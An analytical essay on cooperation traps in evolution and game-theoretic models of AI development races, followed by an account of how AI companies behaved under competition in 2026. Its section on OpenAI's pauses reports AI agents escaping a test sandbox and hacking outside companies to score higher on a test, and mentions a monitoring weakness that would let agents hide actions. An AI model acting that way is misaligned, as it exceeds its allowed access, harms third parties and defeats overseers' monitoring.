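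Relatives that live near each other also compete for space, which can cancel the benefit of helping each other. But differences between neighbouring groups can protect cooperators from cheaters. *Allopatric divergence of cooperators confers cheating resistance* reports a *Myxococcus* cheater that could exploit the strain it came from but not distantly related ones. Such a cheater might not spread far in soil with many different strains.

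Unrelated individuals can cooperate if they expect to deal with each other again. In the prisoner's dilemma between two firms, a firm that switches to haste against a careful partner gains 0.10 in that round. If the partner responds with haste in every later round, the cheating firm gets 1.00 each time instead of 1.20. It then loses overall if each round has more than a one in three chance of leading to another, because it can expect more than half a further round. Retaliation of this kind works best between pairs. On Alexander's lake, a fish farmer who switched off his filter to get back at one neighbour would also pollute the water of 998 others.

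Punishment can be aimed more precisely. According to *The Limits of Our Explanation*, Manhes and Velicer exposed cooperating *Myxococcus* to continual exploitation and found that it evolved a way to suppress the cheaters, though nobody knows exactly how. Another bacterium, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, releases cyanide, and its cheaters can't make the enzyme that breaks it down. The poison reaches all the bacteria but harms only those without the enzyme, so the cooperators don't have to find the cheaters, which people usually need inspectors and courts to do.

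### Major transitions

Sometimes former competitors cooperate so closely that they become parts of one reproducing unit. Biologists call this a major evolutionary transition. Genes that once copied themselves separately joined into genomes, and single cells joined into bodies.

A human body is one such unit. Its cells cooperate because they all grow from one fertilised egg and start out genetically identical. Selection therefore has almost no variation to act on inside the body, and the within-group term of the Price equation is close to zero. Reece and colleagues use this to explain why body cells have evolved to kill themselves when their death benefits the whole. If a cheating cell does get into the eggs or sperm, its descendants in the next generation will make up an entire body, with no cooperators to exploit. New mutations during a lifetime can still restart competition between cells,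 which may lead to cancer.

A bottleneck can favour cooperation even when it is much wider than a single egg. In *Bottleneck size drives the evolution of cooperative traits*, researchers took *Myxococcus* through ten cycles of growth, starvation and predation, carrying either 1% or 15% of the cells into each new cycle. The smaller transfers, of about 100,000 cells, favoured cooperators, while the larger ones let exploiters coexist with them.

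Transitions don't end competition altogether, because the new units compete with each other. In Rönn's *The Fragility of Life Hypothesis and the Evolution of Cooperation*, a table pairs each level of life with a harmful form of competition and whatever came to restrain it. Short strands of RNA, for example, copy themselves faster than longer ones that carry useful information, and Rönn thinks cell membranes probably gave the longer strands a refuge. The last row lists arms races between nations and companies, with a question mark where the restraint should be. (Some researchers also ask whether evolvable AI could bring about another transition.)

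### The fragility of life hypothesis

Rönn thinks it would be survivorship bias to conclude from a table of successful transitions that cooperation always wins in the end. He compares it to a Second World War story in which the Allies planned to armour bombers where the returning planes had been hit. The statistician Abraham Wald pointed out that planes hit elsewhere hadn't returned, so the armour belonged where the survivors were undamaged. Rönn's fragility of life hypothesis is that life produces the causes of its own destruction, and that Earth may simply have been lucky.

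He illustrates this with ten billion sealed rooms, each with its own ecosystem. In every generation, a sixth of the population is born with a "kamikaze gene" that makes its carriers consume resources aggressively and eventually destroys the room. After 126 generations only one room still supports life, and its inhabitants conclude from their long history that life is stable. The figure of one surviving room is correct if a sixth of the *rooms* die in each generation, since 10 billion × (5/6)^126 ≈ 1. Knowing that a sixth of the individuals carry the gene isn't enough to calculate it, because the number of rooms that die then depends on how the gene spreads within them.

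The thought experiment shows that survival alone is no evidence of how large the danger was, because anyone who can ask whether their world survived will find that it did. One possible reply is that if worlds usually died young, most observers would live early in their world's history, so finding oneself in generation 126 would be surprising. This reply has some force in the rooms, where every generation has inhabitants who could ask, but less on Earth, where nobody was around to ask for most of life's history.

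Rönn also counts bacteria that poison themselves by changing the acidity of their surroundings as a case of evolutionary suicide, but this evidence is weaker than he suggests. *Modifying and reacting to the environmental pH can drive bacterial interactions* shows that *Pseudomonas veronii* makes its surroundings so alkaline that it dies out, and that adding a buffer to slow the change saves it. The experiment doesn't show a new variant outcompeting an old one, so it gives no evidence that selection drove the bacteria to destroy themselves.

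Rönn also lists mass extinctions that living things may have caused. About 2.4 billion years ago, cyanobacteria began to release oxygen, which was poisonous to many other organisms. This fits the broad definition of an evolutionary trap, which includes harm to others, but it isn't evolutionary suicide, because cyanobacteria still exist. Rönn labels the causes he lists as hypothesised, and for two of the six events he also mentions volcanic activity.

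The apparent absence of aliens is ambiguous evidence too. Rönn cites Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and Drexler, who estimated how probable the major transitions were and concluded that we might be alone in the observable universe. But a transition can be improbable because the right innovation hardly ever arises, and in that case life elsewhere would have stayed simple rather than destroyed itself. Rönn's last piece of evidence, the history of nuclear near-misses, covers one species over less than a century.

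So we can't learn from the survivors how often such traps kill all life. We can learn more about smaller traps, because we are still here to count the populations that died. The soil simulations avoid survivorship bias completely, because Abs and colleagues started every population themselves and recorded those that died as well as those that survived. Most populations in isolated sites died, while cooperation could last on the grid.

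Rönn admits he doesn't know whether his hypothesis is true. In a reply to a reader, he said one of the strongest arguments against it is that a single mutant is unlikely to kill all life if life is diverse enough, and whatever remains can recover. The grid works in a similar way, because neighbours recolonise emptied sites. This protection is weakest against damage to something all life shares, such as the atmosphere, because there may be no unharmed neighbours left to recolonise.

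## Models of the race to build advanced AI

The careful and hasty firms could have kept competing for customers for as long as the industry lasted. Most models of AI development add a finish line, a capability that companies or states expect to give a large advantage to whoever reaches it first. That prize can matter far more than anything they earn on the way.

This section covers two of these models in full. In the first, teams choose how careful to be, and in the second, they copy whoever is doing well.

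### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions don't affect this risk because their AIs never get built.

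A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the teams don't care which of them wins, and when it is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

The larger μ is, the more skill counts compared with recklessness. Giving up all precautions adds only 1 to a team's score. If capabilities range up to 10 (μ = 10), that will rarely change the winner, but if they range up to 0.1, it will almost always determine who wins.

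Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, even their own, and that all teams choose the same s. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth s(1 − e), so it gains se by winning instead of losing. But with probability 1/n it would have won anyway, and then the cut only adds ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, which gives

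s = μ/(en)

or full safety if μ is at least en. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, safety is one half and half of all races end in disaster. With five teams the figure is 80%. A team only suffers from its own carelessness if it wins, and with more rivals it wins less often, so carelessness costs it less.

Now suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader's safety level is s, the runner-up has to cut its own to just below s − Δ to win, which makes winning worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the level of enmity. The runner-up therefore prefers to cut its safety and win whenever se is greater than Δ, and the leader can prevent this only by lowering its own safety to Δ/e. With full enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.3, the leader wins with a safety level of 0.3 and a 70% chance of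 disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the case in which each team knows only its own capability. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | μ | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
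| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

The race is safer when skill matters more and when there is less enmity between teams. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous, but can make it safer when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. At an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%.

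Surprisingly, teams can take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities. In the second row, two teams without this information both stay fully safe, because a small cut in safety would probably not change who wins. Once they can see each other's capabilities, the leader has to give up some safety to stay ahead in the three races out of four where the gap is less than 1. In the remaining quarter, the lead is large enough to be secure, but the leader was already fully safe, so the information can't make it any safer. However, if skill and enmity are both low, the race can be safer when every team knows all the capabilities than when each knows only its own.

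The trap in this model comes from the teams' choices, since nothing in the model reproduces. The model also caps enmity at 1. At that level, a disaster is no worse for a team than losing to a rival, so a team that is about to lose has no reason to avoid a disaster.

### Unsafe development that spreads by imitation

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, let safe and unsafe development compete in a population of teams. The teams race in pairs, and each race has these parameters:

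- W is the number of rounds a safe team needs to finish.
- B is the prize for finishing first, which the teams split if they tie.
- b is the market revenue in each round, which the teams share in proportion to their speed.
- c is what safety costs a safe team in each round.
- v is the speed of an unsafe team compared with a safe one, so that an unsafe team finishes in W/v rounds.
- p is the probability that a team which is always unsafe has a disaster and loses everything it earned. A team that is unsafe half the time runs half the risk.
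- q is the probability, in each round, that someone discovers a team's unsafe work. The team then loses that round's revenue.

Some teams are always safe and some are always unsafe. Others are conditionally safe. They start out safe and then do whatever their rival did in the previous round. Teams compare their earnings and tend to copy those who earn more. At the imitation strength Han and colleagues mostly used, a team has a 73% chance of copying one that earns 10 more per round. Very occasionally a team tries another strategy at random.

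In a short race the prize is so large that we can ignore the revenue and the cost of safety. Two safe teams get half the prize each over W rounds, or B/2W per round. Two unsafe teams finish v times as fast but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − p, so each gets (1 − p)vB/2W. Safety is therefore better for everyone if (1 − p)v is less than 1, which means

p > 1 − 1/v

An unsafe team that races a safe one gets the whole prize, worth (1 − p)vB/W per round, and leaves the safe team with almost nothing. To see which type spreads, Han and colleagues asked which is likelier to take over a population of the other when it starts from a single team. In a large population, that is whichever earns more when half the teams are of each type. Safe teams pass this test if 1/2 is more than (1 − p)v(1 + 1/2), or

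p > 1 − 1/(3v)

The range between these two risk levels is the model's "dilemma zone", where everyone would be better off if all teams developed AI safely, but unsafe development spreads. If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, the zone runs from a 33% risk of disaster to 78%.

One of their settings makes a convenient worked case, with a race of 100 rounds, a prize of 10,000, revenue of 4, a safety cost of 1, an unsafe speed of 1.5 and a one in two chance of discovery. Two safe teams each get 50 per round from the prize and 2 from revenue, and pay 1 for safety, which leaves 51. An unsafe team that races a safe one gets 150 per round from the prize and an average of 1.2 from revenue. If its risk of disaster is 60%, it keeps 40% of this on average, or about 60.5. The other payoffs follow in the same way:

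| | p = 20% | p = 60% | p = 70% | p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 51.0 | 51.0 | 51.0 | 51.0 |
| Safe against unsafe | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Unsafe against safe | 121.0 | 60.5 | 45.4 | 15.1 |
| Both unsafe | 61.2 | 30.6 | 23.0 | 7.7 |

At 60%, the race is a prisoner's dilemma: two unsafe teams earn 30.6 each, but would earn 51 each if both were safe. At 70%, the race is still in the dilemma zone but is now a coordination game, in which safety spreads only once about 79% of the population is safe. At 90%, that threshold falls to about 14%. At 20% there is no trap, because unsafe development spreads and leaves the teams better off.

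Conditional safety hardly helps in a short race. By the time the conditionally safe team retaliates, its unsafe rival is already ahead and will take the prize, so the team can only compete for the revenue. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma between two firms, by contrast, there were always later rounds in which the other firm could punish cheating.

Races with more teams are worse, because one unsafe team is enough to beat all the safe ones. With five teams instead of two, the dilemma zone widens to cover 33% to 94%.

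*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested a race of this kind with human players. Those who fell behind turned to unsafe development. Players also tended to choose it less when the risk of disaster was higher, as an evolutionary model fitted to their choices predicts, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out that risk had no effect.

### When regulation helps

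In the worked case from the dilemma zone, even catching every unsafe team in every round would not remove the incentive to be unsafe. An unsafe team racing a safe one would lose all its revenue but still average 60 from the prize, while a safe team racing another safe team would get 51. The punishment has to be large compared with the prize. A further penalty of 10 per round would stop a lone unsafe team from spreading among safe ones, but the penalty would have to be about 29 for a lone safe team to do better in a population of unsafe ones. Han and colleagues conclude that, in short races, controlling how fast teams develop is essential.

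A rule that enforces safety helps little outside the dilemma zone. When the risk of disaster is above the zone, teams end up acting safely without the rule, although it might make them do so sooner. When the risk is below the zone, the rule does harm by the model's measure. At a 20% risk, it would cut each team's earnings from 61.2 to 51.

Long races can have the opposite problem, with competition favoring safety even when every team would earn more by taking risks. If the same race lasts a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round and the teams compete for revenue. At a 20% risk of disaster, two unsafe teams earn 1.2 each and two safe teams earn 1 each. But safe teams take over, because a safe team gets the whole market whenever its rival is caught developing unsafely. Without inspections, unsafe development would spread and every team would earn 1.6. Han and colleagues therefore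 recommend encouraging risk-taking in such cases.

This advice depends on whom we count. What they call social welfare is the average payoff of the teams in the race, and even when they let a disaster hurt others, the others are rival teams. Customers and bystanders don't appear. In the long race, taking risks gains each team 0.6 per round at a 20% risk of disaster, so it stops being worthwhile overall if a disaster costs outsiders more than 3 for every round the team has worked. For a technology that people fear precisely because of what it might do to outsiders, this is a large omission. (The results for conditionally safe teams in long races are also doubtful. In the main version of the model, a team that copies its rival's unsafe methods gets the higher revenue without any of the risk.)

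Later models also include users. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) studies repeated dealings between developers and users, with no prize at the end. Users can check whether a product is safe, but each check subtracts from their payoff. Trust in this model means checking less often.

Invented figures show how the payoffs work. Suppose a developer earns 4 in each round that a user adopts its product, safety costs the developer 1 per round, and the two interact for ten rounds. If the user checks and leaves after one unsafe round, an unsafe developer averages 0.4 per round and a safe one earns 3. Checking therefore keeps developers safe even without fines. But once all developers are safe, users who don't check do slightly better than those who do, others copy them, and checking dies out. An unsafe developer can then earn 4 per round, which beats 3 unless the fine is larger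 than the cost of safety.

Fines aren't enough on their own either. If users have given up on AI because all of it is unsafe, a developer that pays for safety still has no customers and loses what it spent. Bashir and colleagues found that for AI systems to be safe and widely used, fines must exceed the cost of safety, and checks must be cheap enough that users keep making them at least occasionally.

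Regulators may also fail to do their job. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), regulators are players who choose whether to enforce the rules, and users may base their trust on the regulators' reputation. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds commentators who investigate developers or regulators, because users need a source of information about them.

### Which game states are playing

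People who compare AI to an arms race usually have states in mind, above all the United States and China. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models their rivalry as a prisoner's dilemma. It assumes that states care more about relative capability than about absolute safety, so a state that slows down for safety while its rival races on always loses. The dispute is about whether states have these priorities.

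Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, leave the matter open. Two states each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. The first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking in most tasks, gets A, and the other gets B. A state that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance x of being first, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both bear an expected cost c from possible catastrophes. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

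(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a coordination game if the left side is smaller. Take A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, so that accelerating against a slower rival is worth 2. If the expected cost is 1, each state accelerates whatever the other does. If it is 3, neither wants to accelerate as long as the other holds back.

Mutual acceleration remains stable, though, however large the cost c is. Once one state accelerates, both bear the cost, so the other may as well compete for the prize. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress ways for each state to verify what the other is doing. In a version with many rounds, restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and ordinary AI brings large benefits in the meantime. This resembles the difference between Han and colleagues' short and long races.

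*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose between racing and pacing themselves while safety research advances at its own steady speed. When the leading firm's AI gets ahead of the research, the firms risk a disaster that permanently ends profits for both. Faster safety research and more patient firms make pacing more likely. But even when safety research moves almost as fast as AI can, racing by both firms can still be an equilibrium.

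Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, doubts that the incentives favour racing at all. In *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (2023), she argued that one side in a traditional arms race can pull ahead and win, whereas the winner of an AI race may be the AI rather than the developer who finishes first. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), she accepts that companies and countries are going fast and say that they are racing, but argues that going fast isn't clearly good for them, even if they are selfish. She compares them to chess champions who play each other fiercely at an event where all the prizes are for checkers, since the fact that they are competing doesn't show that the incentives reward it.

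Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions that might lead the United States to race also give it reasons not to. These assumptions are that superintelligence will bring decisive military power and that states put survival first. A rival that expects the same military advantage might go to war to prevent its defeat, and a state that puts survival first shouldn't want to rush a system it may be unable to control. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, in which each side would hold back if it could count on the other to do so.

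One objection to Grace accepts that the danger is real but holds that it doesn't affect the decision to race. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a misaligned AGI harms the winner and the losers alike, so the catastrophe cancels out of each player's decision. Suppose winning is worth V, a catastrophe does harm D to everyone, and its probability is r whoever wins. The expected value is V − rD for the winner and −rD for the loser, so the difference is V however large D is. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* applies this reasoning to states that would rather risk catastrophe than accept certain defeat.

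The algebra is correct, but it assumes that somebody will build the system anyway and that the risk will be the same whoever does. If one player's restraint reduces the risk, D matters again. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), allows for this. In its model, a state either races, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses, which carries none. A safe win is worth 1, and if the winner takes all, a safe loss is worth 0. A catastrophe is worth −C, where C can be greater than 1.

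For two equally capable states that are fairly sure superintelligence is possible, the formulas give two thresholds for C. If C is below about 1.6, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if the other does. Above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races. The outcome can differ when the states are unequal. For example, if C is 2 and the leader has an 88% chance of winning at equal effort, the leader pauses, but the other state takes the opportunity to race.

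The highest threshold exists because a state that pauses in this model can still win. Against an equal rival that races, it has an 18% chance of winning, and if it wins, it does so safely. Roussel and colleagues present the pause as a moratorium, but it is closer to slow, careful development. If pausing meant giving up any chance of winning, the catastrophe would cancel out again and no state would pause alone. They may well be right that a mutual halt can be in each state's interest, but the model gives less support for stopping alone.

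Players also act on their own estimates of the danger, which may be wrong. If a catastrophe means a loss of 20 in the example with A = 10 and B = 2, a government that puts the risk from acceleration at 15% expects a loss of 3 and would hold back if its rival did. One that puts the risk at 5% expects a loss of 1 and accelerates whatever its rival does. Against this rival, the first government does best to accelerate too, even though it still believes the risk is 15%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that officials might accept even a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

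I think this reply limits Grace's argument without refuting it. She is right that we can't tell whether racing is in people's interest by watching them race. But if caution slows developers down, those who doubt the danger will tend to be in front, and their mistake won't hold them back until the catastrophe happens. In that case, evidence that persuaded the doubters would help more than a treaty among those who are already worried.

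Roussel and colleagues believe perceptions are moving in the right direction, citing open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 safety summit at Bletchley Park and the new AI safety institutes. These show growing concern, but a government can set up an institute without becoming more willing to lose a race.

### What depends on a winner taking all

*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that advanced AI might support several coexisting solutions instead of a single winner. If so, some of the results above would not hold.

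The clearest case is the short race in Han and colleagues' model, where teams face a prisoner's dilemma when the risk of disaster is 60%. If the teams share the prize in proportion to their speed, as they already share the revenue, an unsafe team that races a safe one gets 60% of the prize instead of all of it. Its payoff falls from 60.5 to 36.5, while a safe team would earn 51 against the same rival. Against an unsafe rival, a safe team earns 41.8 and an unsafe team earns 30.6. A safe team therefore earns more against either kind of rival, although unsafe development is as fast and as risky as before.

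In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only one team builds an AI, and the level of enmity determines how much the other teams mind losing. If teams would benefit as much from a rival's success as from their own, none has a reason to cut safety. Abraham and colleagues' race is likewise a prisoner's dilemma only if coming first is much better than coming second, and they mention that a follower might even do better by learning from the leader. When the states in Roussel and colleagues' model are equal, letting the loser keep 30% of the value of winning lowers the threshold for a stable mutual pause from 1.6 to 0.8.

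Sharing the final prize would not remove the trap between users and developers, because Bashir and colleagues' model has no such prize. In that model, unsafe products spread when users stop checking and fines are too low. Sharing would not remove the trap for the careful and hasty firms either, because a firm that skipped tests gained only a slightly higher rate of growth.

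## How AI developers have behaved under competition

The race models assume that a developer cuts safety because a rival might otherwise win. Company announcements that appear to support this assumption can mislead, because a company may blame its rivals without having relaxed any precaution. Even when a company does relax one, more careful developers may not have lost any customers. Competition selects against caution only if more careful developers end up with less money, fewer staff or a weaker position than less careful ones.

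### What developers say about their rivals

Developers often attribute their actions to pressure from rivals. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They wrote that "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down alone. Axios described this as a prisoner's dilemma (*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). One signer, the OpenAI research scientist Alex Zhao, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that governments afraid of falling behind might tolerate catastrophic risks.

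The heads of the companies say much the same. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, called the trillions of dollars at stake in AI a "trap" in a January 2026 essay, as Quartz reported. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) added in September that a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives can make AI's risks more acute. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and his co-founder Greg Brockman complained in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, that the company has to make safety decisions without knowing whether other developers keep to comparable standards.

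Such statements are weak evidence, because a company that wanted to go fast anyway would also blame its rivals. A leading company might also gain from rules that bind everyone. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture". Sacks argued that only large developers can absorb the fixed costs of regulation.

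Statements to investors deserve a little more weight, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce its revenue, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on the blog Tech Trenches. But companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, so the warning shows only that Anthropic thinks caution might hurt it commercially, not whether it has.

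### The promise Anthropic dropped

The best evidence that competition weakens precautions is a change Anthropic made in February 2026 to its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework that tied stricter safeguards to more capable models. Under the original version, published in September 2023, Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models advanced faster than its safeguards (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Version 3.0 removed this commitment.

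In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Tests had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Longer studies took so much time that more powerful models were out before they finished.
- The political climate had turned against regulation, so Anthropic could not expect governments to make its rivals take the same precautions.
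- One company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report in which the security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

None of these reasons involves a particular rival getting ahead. If nobody can meet a security standard, that explains why Anthropic would have had to pause, but not why it would rather drop the promise. To justify that choice, the company needs an argument about what other developers would do during a pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, identifies a collective action problem as the company's main justification. The level of catastrophic risk depends on every leading developer, so one company that stops may lose its place without making the world much safer. This is close to the reasoning of a player in a prisoner's dilemma.

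The change removed a promise about the future but no safeguard already in use. Anthropic had activated its stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025, at what it calls reasonable cost, and says it has improved them since. It now separates the measures it will take regardless of what other developers do from those it thinks the whole industry needs. It must also publish nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models.

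Dropping a safety commitment can damage trust in a developer and its competitors. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, and that some now consider safety commitments from any developer worthless. Earlier versions of the policy allowed Anthropic to revise the commitments if other developers made no similar ones, but some of its own employees had described the policy as binding. This loss of trust makes the trap harder to escape when careful developers need to trust each other before they can hold back.

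The same policy had earlier encouraged caution at other companies. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first publication. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he describes how it works in hiring. When recruits say they joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in it. He is describing his own company's success, and a recruit who wants to please a new employer may exaggerate. But developers clearly can copy each other's precautions as well as their shortcuts.

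### Why developers paused

Competitive pressure does not always determine what developers do. In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI twice stopped training while its rivals carried on.

OpenAI has twice paused training after its own systems escaped. On 21 July it revealed that AI agents in a locked testing environment had reached the internet and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios reported at the end of July that Altman had said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety.

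In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The company then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed what they had found and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

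Outsiders can confirm only part of this work. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, had also found weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

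OpenAI also shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September, and Anthropic paused its higher-risk training in August. Amodei acknowledged similar but less severe incidents at Anthropic, and argued that every leading developer should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it.

Current and former employees also put pressure on AI companies. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI grew more cautious after resignations and public warnings from former researchers. Ya Libnan relays Axios reporting that by November many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies could no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some wanted to stop training new ones.

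Anthropic has the stronger claim to foresight. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and that no incident prompted the delay. (Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities.) He calls the delay very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic used the time to improve its security and the alignment of its models. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026), dozens of engineers had already moved from making models more capable to safety and related work, and more than 100 other employees were to follow. Smaller experiments continued, which will make up for some of the lost time.

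Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that the company alone decides when it is ready. Anthropic also kept selling new models. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and two more models ten days before its shares began trading on 19 November. Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic did move something, because the prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month.

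An earlier case is harder to dismiss as publicity. In October, Amodei wrote, as quoted by Tech Trenches, that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. If his account is accurate, Anthropic was holding back a valuable model in the same month it dropped its promise to pause. So a company's decision to drop a commitment is weak evidence of how it will behave when it has a dangerous model.

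The incidents also changed the incentives. The trap between careful and hasty firms depended on others bearing most of the harm from haste. When a developer's agents break into other companies, the developer bears part of the harm itself, through its reputation, staff and security. It may then be in the developer's interest to stop and repair the damage, even if its rivals keep going. Caution that depends on such incidents is fragile, though, because it comes only after a failure that people notice and survive. In the race that Armstrong and colleagues modelled, the first disaster leaves no chance to become more cautious.

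### What caution cost

OpenAI says it made its September pause "at a real competitive cost", but it gave no figure in its statement. Anthropic has published more because it was preparing to sell shares.

Anthropic's revenue was $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026), compared with $4.59 billion in all of 2025. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) gives $11.56 billion for the second quarter and $16.96 billion for the third. Together, these figures imply about $4.7 billion for the first quarter, so revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third.

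Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the quarter when it was holding back Mythos, so there is no sign in these figures that it lost much revenue by doing so. There is also no sign that OpenAI's pauses sent customers to Anthropic. If they had, we might expect Anthropic to have grown faster in the third quarter, but it added $5.4 billion in that quarter and $6.8 billion in the one before. OpenAI had more demand than it could meet in September, when it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because use of its new model, Astra, was straining its computing capacity.

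All this is a poor test of what caution costs a company. Quarterly figures in a prospectus are usually unaudited. Anthropic's net loss for the nine months, about $104 billion, came mostly from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar items, so it is a very poor measure of how the business performed. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, but it was also spending far more on computing.

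A bigger problem is that the published figures end too early to show whether slowing down lost either company customers. A developer that pauses training can keep selling its existing models, and it loses customers later, if its next model arrives after a rival's. The figures stop on 30 September, a day before OpenAI resumed training and more than a month before Anthropic's six-week delay began.

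Investors didn't punish the delay either. Anthropic disclosed it in its prospectus and then raised $81.3 billion when it went public, in what UA.News calls the largest such sale in history. The shares rose about 7% on the morning of Amodei's second essay. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy them that day, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to the essay.

The company's overall headcount grew by some 170% in a year, to about 5,300 at the end of September. This fits Amodei's claim that responsible practices attract people, though a company whose revenue has risen roughly thirteenfold in a year would probably attract them anyway.

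Holding back may become harder. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, which is more than 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. To meet commitments that large, a company needs its sales to keep growing, so it can less easily let a rival release a better model first.

### The calls to slow down together

In his September essay, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside every leading developer, common limits on the pace of AI within democratic countries, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Altman agreed within hours. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, posted "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

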